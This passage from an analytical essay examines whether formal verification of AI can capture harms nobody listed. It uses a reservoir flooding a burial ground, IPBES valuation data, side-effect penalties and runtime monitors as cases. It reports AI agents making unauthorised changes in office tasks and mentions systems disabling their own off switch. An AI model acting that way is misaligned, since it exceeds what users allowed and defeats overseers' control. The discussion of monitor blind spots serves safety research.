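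This reasoning works less well if the farmer knows that the other 999 farms always irrigate in July. One more pump then has almost no chance of making the difference, because the others have already dried out the marsh. The formal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues has the same difficulty, because switching off one controller changes nothing while the other 999 keep pumping. At least 596 would have to stop together to save the marsh. All 1,000 controllers could therefore satisfy a specification that only forbids each one to cause harm.

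Parfit's appeal to what people do together fits this case better, and a shared limit puts it into practice. The river authority can enforce the limit without first deciding whether one farm's 9.9 litres are a harm.

### Which values of nature researchers measure

Somebody still has to decide how much the marsh matters. The fullest survey of how researchers value nature is the Values Assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which then had 139 member governments. According to IPBES's *Media Release* (2022), 82 experts worked on it for four years and drew on more than 13,000 references. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) report in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* that the experts identified about 79,000 valuation studies and reviewed 1,163 in depth.

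Of the studies reviewed, 74% focused on instrumental values, which treat nature as a means to something else, such as fish to sell. Another 20% focused on intrinsic values, the worth of nature for its own sake. Only 6% focused on relational values, such as a fishing family's attachment to its marsh. Half of the studies used biophysical indicators, so money wasn't the only measure. But Pascual and colleagues found that researchers tend to identify only the values that existing methods can easily show. Most studies also considered only people alive today, which makes it easy to neglect an extinction debt.

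Fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report that anyone used their results in a policy decision. The share actually used may be higher, because a ministry can use a study without that use being recorded in it. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim by the head of the UN Development Programme, in a comment published with the assessment, that fewer than 5% find their way into policy. Even so, this is a poor record for research meant to inform decisions, and only 2% of the studies consulted the people affected about the findings.

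The restoration of Chilika Lagoon in India shows that officials can use a wider range of values. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dedicated authority took account of conservationists and fishers. The restoration involved monitoring water flow, fish diversity, incomes, religious sites and the relationship between fishers and dolphins. In 2001, the lagoon came off an international list of wetlands in trouble. When values have no common measure, the paper recommends considering them in parallel instead of adding them up. Fewer than 1% of the studies in the 2022 review did so.

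Later research suggests that the choice of method still hides some values. In a 2025 study of a protected area, *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices*, local people stressed relational values when answering open questions but gave them less priority when marking valued places on a map. A modeller who used only the map would have missed part of what local people cared about. *Toward a relational biodiversity economics* argues that economic procedures often overlook such values because the usual metrics leave them out.

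### How AI assessments treat environmental harm

Research on AI's own environmental effects is similarly narrow. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of these effects published through 2024. Energy use and carbon dioxide accounted for 72% of them, water for less than 5%, and biodiversity rarely came up.

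The boundary problem also affects research on AI's impact. Of the studies of particular applications, 92% described AI's impact as positive, compared with 53% of studies of systemic effects, such as people consuming more when something becomes cheaper. Part of the gap arises because researchers often choose applications designed to help the environment. Only 11% of the environmental studies looked at systemic effects, so the more favourable kind of study dominates the literature.

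Audits and incident records also have gaps. *Impact Matters!* (2026) cites a survey of AI auditing tools that covers fairness, explainability and privacy but nothing environmental. The AI Incident Database records an alleged "harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Unlike a chemical spill, a marsh that dries out over 20 years has no obvious date to enter. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) counted 24 of 1,498 incidents from another collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, under socioeconomic and environmental harms combined. Incidents filed under other headings can also receive an environmental rating, so 24 isn't a full count.

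Experts are concerned about environmental harm from AI despite the low numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of reaching a catastrophic level within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These are opinions rather than tested forecasts. The survey didn't directly include harm to animals, and five years is too short to capture most extinction debts.

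Companies can easily omit harms that are spread over everyone. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to US investors. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because no single victim can hold a company to account for harm that falls on everyone. Their explanation concerns social harms, but it would also fit damage to a marsh that nobody owns.

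Some newer work is broader. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI models, has seven environmental categories, including advice that puts fast construction ahead of protecting a habitat. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) want developers to assess life-cycle and systemic effects before releasing a model, though they concede the size of these effects is uncertain.

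### Proxies and cumulative limits

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that environmental regulators faced these problems long before AI. Regulators can protect a river without a complete model of it. European authorities judge rivers partly by the fish, plants and invertebrates in them. Mayfly larvae can reveal pollution that washed away before anyone took a water sample.

American law also has cumulative limits much like the controllers' quotas. Under the Clean Water Act, regulators set the total amount of a pollutant that a damaged river or lake can receive, then divide it:

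total limit = shares for pipes + shares for diffuse sources and natural background + safety margin

In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency used this method to limit the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay to 185.9 million pounds a year, and divided that amount among six states and the District of Columbia. A specification could adopt such a share as a limit, and a verifier could check whether a system stays within it. This suggests that formal methods can address diffuse harm.

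The limits still miss some losses. The Clean Water Act requires permits for discharges from pipes but generally not for fertiliser that rain washes off fields, so a verified factory can keep to its share while farms exceed theirs. Regulators also tend to set limits for one pressure at a time. Fish that could survive low water, warm water or extra nitrogen alone may die from all three together, even if each is within its limit. Because of extinction debts, a limit based on the species present today may be too loose to prevent their loss.

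Proxies also miss losses. If the authority measures the river at a gauge upstream of the marsh, a controller that must keep the gauge reading high could draw its water from just downstream of the gauge. Moving the gauge would fix that, but no gauge measures relational values. If the authority barred the families who used to fish at the marsh, the marsh could still get its 6,000 litres and have plenty of mayflies.

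## Whether missing harms can be added openly

The river authority's model has no variable for the families who used to fish at the marsh. But the model is a written document, so somebody could point out the gap and the modellers could fill it. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI give this reply to most complaints about omitted harms. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state every assumption behind the claim that a system is safe enough, and regulators or the public can challenge them.

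The reply rests on five premises:

1. A written model shows what it contains.
2. Someone will notice what is absent.
3. Modellers can express the missing harm in variables.
4. The people affected can get it adopted.
5. The verifier can still handle the enlarged model.

An omitted harm gets into the proof only if all five conditions hold. If each held four times in five, given the ones before it, about a third of omitted harms would get in (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Multiplying probabilities makes any chain of five conditions look weak, and defenders can answer that models go through many revisions. Three independent attempts would raise the share to about 70%. But attempts are rarely independent, because a group that has no lawyer for one attempt usually has none for the next. A third attempt would also come too late to prevent some harms, such as the flooding of a burial ground.

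### What a reader can see

Anyone can search the reservoir model for "grave" and see that it is missing. This is an advantage over a system whose assumptions nobody has written down.

How much a reader learns from a world model depends on how the modellers built it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. The lowest level has no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. A trained black-box simulator ranks one step higher. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, even if machine learning helped to produce them.

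Specifications vary in the same way. One kind states the overall rule in logic but relies on neural networks to recognise the human concepts in it. If the rule were "never flood a sacred site", a reader couldn't tell whether the network counts a slope with 40 unmarked graves as a sacred site. This may be worse than an obvious gap, because the families would see their concern on the list and stop looking for gaps.

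The owner may also keep the model private. Defenders point out that cryptography can prove that a system has some property without revealing anything else, which would help rival states or companies that don't trust each other. The families, however, would get a certificate without being able to read the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that all parties can audit, but the families count as a party only if a law or a contract gives them access.

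Defenders also want version control, which records every change to a model. If an engineer deleted the shore path because it kept causing proofs to fail, the record would show who deleted it and when, which would be good evidence for anyone who knew to look for it.

### Noticing a harm that has no name

A list of variables doesn't show what it leaves out, so readers have to learn what is missing from somewhere else. The families know about their graves, but other people may know that something is wrong without being able to say what it is.

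In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people are at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience because their society has no shared concept for it. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly molested her, and she became ill from the stress and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only cite personal reasons for leaving, and her claim failed. In 1975, she met other women with similar experiences, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment".

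A world model of Wood's workplace in 1974 could have tracked pay, hours and accidents without showing anything wrong. Even if Cornell had published the model, Wood couldn't have named the missing variable, because she had no concept of sexual harassment. The professor lacked the concept too, but this didn't harm him. Fricker considers the gap unjust because women had been largely shut out of the professions that shape shared concepts, such as law and journalism.

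Gaile Pohlhaus argued in 2012 that marginalised groups often have good concepts that more powerful people decline to learn. Her account fits the reservoir case better, because the families can say exactly what they would lose. Openness helps them more than it would have helped Wood, although they still have to persuade the dam's owner.

AI might notice some of the missing harms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Finding such cases won't reveal a missing variable. Two specifications for the reservoir can differ only on water levels, inflows and gates, so every case the system finds will be about those.

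An AI critic that compares the model with what people have written about dams is more promising. Dams have flooded many cemeteries, so the critic would probably flag graves. Such a critic would have been much less useful to Wood, because in 1974 people had written little about what happened to her under any name. It would also generate hundreds of unproductive questions, and somebody would have to decide which questions to pursue.

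### Several definitions of one harm

Modellers can express some missing harms but not others. A few variables were enough to describe most of what was wrong with the interviews in the hall, but nobody has a unit for measuring what the boys at Timber Creek didn't learn. Some communities also won't disclose the information a model would need.

People may also agree that a harm belongs in the model but disagree about how to define it. Suppose the dam's owner says the burial ground is damaged when water stands over it. An archaeologist also counts waterlogged soil as damage, and the families also count being unable to visit. When a good specification is hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them.

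These two options treat a minority differently. If the verifier has to prove that a plan satisfies all three definitions, a plan that violates the families' definition fails. Suppose instead that the definitions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the families' definition at 0.2, and that a plan needs to satisfy 75% of the total weight. A plan that violates only the families' definition scores 80% and passes. The controller could still cut the families off from the graves, even though the specification includes that harm and defines it correctly.

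### Who has to prove what

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe. A developer does this by proving that the system meets its specification. Someone who says the specification omits a harm is making a different claim, and will have to prove it unless a rule says otherwise. The families would need to show that the graves exist, that plan B would flood them and that this matters, while the dam's owner holds the survey and the water records.

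A regulator could shift the burden of proof to the owner. Any harm that somebody names would enter the model as a free variable and stay free until the owner showed what does and doesn't cause it. In the meantime, the verifier would reject every plan, as it did when the modellers left the state of the graves unrestricted. This would give the families a great deal of leverage, but it would give the same leverage to a rival power company, which could keep the turbines idle by naming a new harm every month.

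It seems more sensible to divide the burden by who can most easily get the evidence. The families would describe the harm and give some reason to think it is real. The owner would then have to include it or show that it won't occur. Someone independent would have to decide, within a fixed time, whether the families' reason was good enough. A verifier can't make that decision, so the arrangement needs a regulator or a court.

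Without such an institution, even an obvious omission can last for decades, as the Yavapai's absence from the Orme Dam reports did.

Sharing specifications creates another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues count reuse as a benefit, because developers can verify new systems at a much lower cost once people have found satisfactory specifications. But if 200 of a company's certificates rely on the same specification, adding one harm could mean checking 200 systems again. The company would have good reason to resist the amendment, even if it thought the families were right.

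### The dispute over the Coordinator

Much of this had already come up in a 1990s argument about office software. The Coordinator was a message program based on the ideas of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his collaborator Fernando Flores. To write to a colleague, a user first chose a label, such as "request" or "promise", from a short list and entered when the action was due. The program tracked these commitments and warned people when one was likely to lapse. Its designers relied on speech act theory, the philosophical view that people often perform an action by saying something, as they do when they promise.

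Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that this approach brought "an agenda of discipline and control". Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected that the meaning of a remark develops between people as they talk, so the sender can't settle it beforehand with a label. The labels also created a record that people could use to hold one another to account. Flores and colleagues had themselves written that the program worked best where users were relatively confident of their position and power, which suggests it did less for people with little of either.

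Suchman contrasted the Coordinator with an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Adults classed young drivers as "teenagers", while the drivers called themselves "hotrodders" and had an elaborate scheme for judging cars and the people in them. The drivers themselves decided who counted as a hotrodder and enforced the rules. In Suchman's view, people who create their own categories can resist those that others impose.

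Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather, a shopkeeper who at first put customers' money in his pocket and paid suppliers out of it. That worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew, both he and the tax authorities needed proper accounts. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, nobody could match one firm's accounts against another's. Winograd concluded that large organisations need shared structure, and that the question is how to impose it appropriately.

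Winograd conceded that explicit labels suit some work better than others. They had done well in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer, but much less well among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that people can represent a situation successfully only with the participation of those who live in it. He also called it a dangerous form of blindness to think that any representation captures everything that matters to those people.

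Suchman replied in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995) that the dispute was about who defined the categories, who had to live under them and whose interests they served, and had never been about whether general categories are useful. Winograd had defended the Coordinator as effective, but people in an organisation want different things, so somebody has to choose what counts as effective. Suchman objected to presenting managers' categories as neutral and universal, because this hides everyone else's concerns, but didn't think the categories were oppressive merely because managers had written them. Suchman also acknowledged that the critique was based on what the designers had written, not on a study of people using the program.

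Winograd and Suchman each make a point that applies to verified AI. Winograd's bookkeeping example supports its defenders, because outsiders can audit a shared format, and a regulator couldn't compare 50 dams if each had its own private notation. But a factory's accounts can be correct and still omit the river it pollutes, so Suchman's question of who chose the entries remains open.

In his reply, Winograd expected people to adapt and reinterpret whatever tools they had, and reports from offices suggest that they did, using some of the Coordinator's features and ignoring others. A clerk who disliked the labels could talk to a colleague in person instead. This part of his reply doesn't carry over to an automated controller, which applies its categories exactly as the modellers wrote them. The people affected can't rely on somebody working around the categories, so they need a formal right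 to change them.

### The cost of a larger proof

Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty variables give about a million states (2²⁰), and 30 give about a billion. A verifier that checked a million states per second would need about a second for 20 variables, 18 minutes for 30 and 36 years for 50. Real verifiers often analyze large groups of states at once instead of checking each one, but a model with many interacting variables can still be too complex for them to check.

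Splitting a proof into parts reduces the work. For the reservoir, one part could prove that a certain rule for the gates keeps the lake at or below 96.8 metres. The other could take that limit as given and prove that the water doesn't cover the burial ground, which lies at 97 metres. The first part needs no variables for graves, and the second needs none for rain or gates. Specialists call a statement that connects the parts, like the 96.8-metre limit here, an interface contract.

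The saving depends on how many variables the parts share. The table shows a model with 30 yes-or-no variables, assuming the contracts between the parts are correct.

| How the proof is divided | Variables in each part | States to check in total |
|---|---|---|
| One proof | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Three parts that share 18 variables | 22 | 12,582,912 |
| Three parts that share 6 variables | 14 | 49,152 |
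| Three parts that share none | 10 | 3,072 |

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of division, but note that some AI components have no specification of their own, so there may be no contract to start from. They point to techniques that infer the parts and their contracts automatically.

Dividing the proof badly can also reintroduce an omission. For example, three separate proofs could each allow the loss of one site on the ten-site ceremonial track. All three could succeed while three sites were lost, which would end the ceremony. The proofs need to share a count of lost sites, which takes more work.

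Until recently, the main objection to amending a verified model was the amount of work it took. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews with 30 people who do such work, identifies maintaining existing proofs as an underexplored obstacle, alongside the expertise that proofs require. AI is now taking over much of this work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries. The proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library, far more than people could have written by hand. A system that can do this could presumably also redo a proof after someone adds a variable to the model.

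But these successes involve properties that are fairly easy to state. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify the software that runs large language models. The project is attractive partly because mathematics specifies exactly how such a model computes the next piece of text from its weights and the text so far. The dam's modellers have no such specification for damage to a burial ground. The premise about verification now has the best evidence of the five, but easier proofs do little to support the other four.

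### The reservoir with the burial ground added

Suppose the families succeed, and the modellers add a variable for the burial ground. Let w(t) be the water level at time t, and let c(t) be 1 if the families have agreed to move the graves and 0 otherwise. The new line in the specification is:

w(t) ≤ 97 or c(t) = 1, at every time t

If storms can raise the lake by at most 0.8 metres, the controller can hold it at up to 96.2 metres. Plan B, at 99 metres, now fails. Plan A, at 96 metres, passes even in the worst storm. If the families later agree to move the graves, the limit no longer applies, so the dam doesn't lose energy output to protect a slope with no graves on it.

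This one-line change is a real improvement. The certificate now guarantees that the water won't cover the burial ground without recorded consent, provided the surveyed height and the storm limit are correct. A monitor could check the storm limit by comparing each storm with it.

However, 97 metres is the height of the grass. If the graves are 1.5 metres deep, they reach down to 95.5 metres, which is below the normal water level under plan A, and water seeping through the slope could soak them. The path along the shore is lower still, at 95 metres. The table shows how much energy would be lost under stricter limits, again assuming that energy is proportional to the drop to the turbines.

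| Rule | Highest normal level | Energy per year | Surface of the burial ground | Bottom of the graves | Shore path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood risk only (plan B) | 99 m | 54.0 GWh | Under water | Under water | Under water |
| Keep water off the surface | 96.2 m | 50.3 GWh | Dry | Probably soaked | Under water |
| Keep water below the graves | 94.7 m | 48.3 GWh | Dry | Dry | Under water in the worst storm |
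| Keep the path dry | 94.2 m | 47.6 GWh | Dry | Dry | Dry |

Protecting the path loses 6.4 GWh a year compared with plan B, or about 12%. The families might accept less protection, perhaps a lower lake only during the week in autumn when most of them visit. The modellers would then have to add a calendar to the model and find out about the visits.

Even the last row covers only the burial ground that somebody reported. If there is another on the opposite shore, and the descendants of the people buried there have moved to the city, the verifier will pass a plan that floods it. The consent variable also records an agreement without showing whether the people who signed spoke for everyone else. The amended certificate might make these omissions harder to raise, since the owner could now say that the model includes cultural heritage.

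### Participation in practice

Defenders might reply that the families should help build the model from the start. Donald Martin Jr. and colleagues propose this for machine learning in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020). In their method, people without technical training work with facilitators to draw diagrams of causes and effects in their own lives, including feedback loops. Developers then use the diagrams to decide what problem a system should solve and which variables it needs. At the reservoir, a family might draw an arrow from the water level to the path, and another from the path to the autumn visit, before an engineer fixes the list of variables.

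The 2020 paper mainly argues for the method. Older evidence comes from companies and public bodies, where groups have built models together for decades. Etiënne Rouwette and colleagues reviewed 107 such cases in 2002 and found that participants generally reported learning something and feeling more committed to the outcome. These results are encouraging, but few of the cases had a comparison group, and feeling committed to a model isn't evidence that it includes the right harms.

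Fernando Delgado and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They examined recent projects, interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects consulted people without giving them much control over the design. In such a project, the families could draw their diagram and the owner could file it away without using it. Something similar happened to the Yavapai's history, which the Bureau of Reclamation recorded in a report that few people saw.

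ARIA's £3.4 million for teams working partly on public deliberation is about 6% of the Safeguarded AI budget, a modest share for the part of the programme least likely to be automated. The questions put to the public matter as much as the money. If organisers ask how many deaths per century people would tolerate, they may get a thoughtful answer about deaths and never hear about the graves. Asking an open question about what people stand to lose would fill more gaps in the model, but the answers would be harder to turn into a specification.

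Publishing something also doesn't mean that anyone will read it. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) invited the public to vote on five statements about whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The page required seven participants and 20 votes before it would analyse where they agreed, but it showed none of either. One neglected web page proves very little, but a world model would be much harder to read than five statements. The families would need someone to explain it to them, and they might need to pay that person.

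### Systems with no written model

The alternative to a verified system is often one that developers trained and tested without a written world model, and that system omits harms too. If nobody thinks to test whether an AI dam operator would flood a burial ground, the test results won't include that harm. Testers find it as hard to notice what is missing as readers of a formal model do, and testers have no list of variables to search.

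Developers of trained systems sometimes publish the principles they train for. The families could probably read those more easily than a specification. But a principle such as "respect cultural heritage" doesn't show what the system will do when the lake is at 96 metres and electricity prices are high. A verified specification is more informative, because the proof connects the written rule to the controller's behaviour in the model. If the families get their line adopted, they will know which plans it excludes.

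Trained systems have the advantage that they might register a harm nobody specified. A language model was trained on a lot of text about cemeteries, so it might flag the flooding of one even if its instructions didn't mention graves. The reservoir's controller can't do that, since it has only the variables that the modellers gave it. But the families couldn't rely on the language model's objection, because it might disappear after the next round of training, and nobody would have a record of the change.

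The defenders are right that a written model is easier to correct than an unwritten one, at least for people who know what they stand to lose and can make the owner listen. The advantage is much smaller for people in Carmita Wood's position. She could have questioned a trained system for hours or read every line of a formal model, and either way she would have had no name for the harm she was looking for.

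## Safeguards for harms that nobody listed

Someone in Carmita Wood's position needs protection that works before anyone has named the harm. Researchers and engineers have proposed safeguards that might provide it: discouraging an AI system from disturbing its surroundings, watching it while it runs, restricting where and for how long people use it, and giving outsiders a way to object.

### Penalties on side effects

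In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the reward for carrying a box across a room depends only on the box, the system may break a vase on the way. Since nobody can list every such accident, researchers looked for a general penalty for changing the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave this idea some support by showing that people can gain if a machine holds unlisted attributes constant.

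Most versions have the same form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure d by the options that the system has destroyed. They first define how easily the system can get from state x to state y:

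R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all the system's possible policies. If γ is 1, R(x; y) is the best available chance of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is then:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0}

The sum runs over all |S| states in the model, so d is the average loss of reachability. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases increases d more. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, would be at its maximum in both cases.

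The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal.

| Baseline | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The world when the system started | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| The world if the system had never acted | Rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

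The last baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, which introduced attainable utility preservation. This method protects the system's ability to pursue other goals. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the system could expect after action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing:

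penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the system does nothing, and an action reduces one of them to 6. The penalty is 4 and the divisor is 20. With λ at 0.67, the action reduces the system's reward by 0.134, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing its task. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

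### What the experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. The possible side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt and blocking a moving pallet. Attainable utility preservation with planning got the best possible result in all five worlds, while relative reachability did so in three, and a system with no penalty in two. The experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but as few as five could be enough. Breaking things makes most goals harder to achieve, so a system that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals often avoids damaging what people care about.

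Relative reachability had failed because of its baseline and because it ignored gains in ability. Krakovna and colleagues later tested both measures with a version of the better baseline, and both did well in three grid worlds. But the researchers chose β by trying eight values in each world and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Designers who hadn't thought of the vase wouldn't have that score.

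*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a harder test, in a game with billions of possible states. The system earned reward for adding or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed patterns of green cells that did not affect its reward. The penalty cut this damage to between 28% and about 75% of its usual level, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, the system earned at least about as much reward as one without the penalty.

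The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from the system's view of the grid. That view included the green cells. The experiments therefore tested harms that the system could observe but that designers had left out of the reward.

Later work was less optimistic about impact penalties. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that nobody has a satisfactory general method for choosing the baseline, the measure or the weight. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway, because the car would crash. If a chemical plant's controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it may release a little poison rather than a lot of harmless oxygen. A high weight keeps the plant shut, but lowering it may result in the poison being released. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025)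 adds that these penalties need observable states, which has restricted them to relatively simple environments.

### Relative reachability at the reservoir

Suppose the dam's model records the lake's level to the nearest metre, from 94 to 100, and the controller can raise or lower it by one metre a day. The controller can return the lake from 99 metres to any other level, so if γ is 1, the penalty for flooding the burial ground is 0. If γ is 0.99, the penalty is about 0.014 compared with staying at 96 metres, because going back takes a few days. The penalty would be the same if the slope held only grass, even though lowering the water won't restore the graves.

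Now suppose somebody adds a variable for whether the graves are intact. They can be intact only at 97 metres or below, so the model has 11 possible states: four levels with intact graves and seven with destroyed ones. Flooding makes the four intact states permanently unreachable, and with γ at 1, the penalty rises to 4/11, or 0.36. The penalty can therefore protect something that the model tracks but the specification never mentions, which is an advantage.

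But the penalty doesn't account for how much anything matters. Suppose the model also tracks a valve seal that the controller can break but not mend, bringing the number of states to 22. Breaking the seal puts 11 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, while the penalty for flooding the graves is still 0.36. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for different states from human feedback, which would help if the families were among the people giving it.

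The choice of baseline can also leave the flooding unpenalized. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) doesn't count the bad outcomes of a default policy as side effects, because the system didn't cause them. If the default policy is to leave the gates closed, rain fills the lake and floods the burial ground under that policy too. The controller might then receive no penalty for flooding the graves, even if its model has a variable for them.

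Attainable utility preservation also depends on which variables are modelled. If every auxiliary goal concerns water levels, destroying the graves makes none of them harder to achieve. In the 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner writes that an ontology is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". That condition fails for unmodelled harms. The method may do better against the danger that concerns Turner most, an AI system that gains enough power to stop people getting what they want. Gaining that power would make the system much better at pursuing almost any goal, so even badly chosen auxiliary goals might reveal the change.

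### Undoing and authorising an agent's actions

*POLAR* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents that edit files and send messages. It describes a gate that scores how well an agent could reverse an action, using relations listed in an ontology. An action with a listed inverse scores high, one that can only be compensated for scores lower, and one with an external side effect scores zero. The score depends on whether someone listed the right relations.

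In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a better safeguard for unlisted actions. They sort actions into five classes and put any unrecognised action into the most cautious one, which requires the agent to ask a person first. They also show that undoing an action may not undo the harm. In one test, an agent creates a database table, someone else adds a row, and the agent then deletes the table, which returns the database to its original state but also deletes the other person's work.

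Another approach is to list what an agent may do and treat every other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks, such as answering an email or moving a meeting. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A list of permissions can catch a harm that nobody has thought of, but only if it comes from an unauthorised action. If the user authorises a reply to a customer and the agent writes a humiliating one, the reply passes. The paper therefore describes its measure as compliance, not actual harm.

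### Runtime monitoring

The dam could have a runtime monitor like the self-driving car's. Suppose the model predicts that the lake will rise by 1 to 3 centimetres in the next hour. A gate jams, and the lake rises by 9 centimetres. The reading is outside the predicted range, so the monitor switches control to a backup controller, which opens a spillway.

The monitor doesn't need a list of the ways gates can fail. A fallen tree or a software error would also trigger the alarm if it changed the water level enough. Monitoring therefore protects against many causes nobody anticipated, as long as they affect a measured quantity.

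But when the controller carries out plan B, the lake covers the burial ground while rising just as predicted, so the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers could add a camera and an AI system that describes its images, and this might well detect gravestones disappearing under water. It would be less useful for detecting a loss of meaning that no camera can show.

More sensitive monitors also raise more false alarms. A monitor that checks a reading every second and raises the alarm at values that should occur once in 10,000 checks will give eight or nine false alarms a day. Operators may then widen the range or start ignoring the alarm.

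Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the system must both detect a change and work out what it means for safety. Monitors, simulators and safety cases may rest on different views of acceptable risk. For example, the monitor's supplier might treat 99.5 metres as normal even though the proof assumed a maximum of 99.

The backup controller can do harm too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over, because its software hadn't recognised that she was underneath. Its designers had intended pulling over as a cautious response.

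### Narrow domains and certificates that expire

Restricting where people use a system can prevent harms that nobody has named. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, at first allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The restriction was meant to prevent collisions, but a car confined to motorways also can't film patients at a clinic door. Regulators later relaxed part of the restriction, raising the speed limit to 130 km/h from 2023. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to seek wider permission, and each extension can affect people whom the original model didn't need to include.

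Time limits on certificates help because the world changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which may invalidate an earlier safety assessment. A certificate could expire after a year, requiring the developers to verify the system again. But if they reuse the same variables, they will miss the same harms.

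The Edwards Dam in Maine shows how a renewal can do more. The dam had blocked the Kennebec River since 1837, keeping migratory fish from their spawning grounds. In 1986, Congress told the federal energy regulator to give fish and wildlife equal consideration with power when it licensed dams. The dam's licence came up for renewal in the 1990s, and the regulator refused it in 1997. Workers breached the dam in 1999, and the fish returned upstream.

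Renewal worked there because the regulator had to apply new criteria and could refuse. But federal licences for dams typically last 30 to 50 years, far too long for software that changes every month. Even with a one-year certificate, renewal would come too late to protect the burial ground if the lake rose in the first week.

### Saying what a proof leaves out

A published statement of exclusions can stop people from relying on a proof for more than it covers. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, publish the assumptions behind them. Their proof that programs can't leak information to one another excludes timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that uses timing to steal data from ordinary processors. The seL4 developers hadn't foreseen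 Spectre, but their statement already excluded the kind of channel it used.

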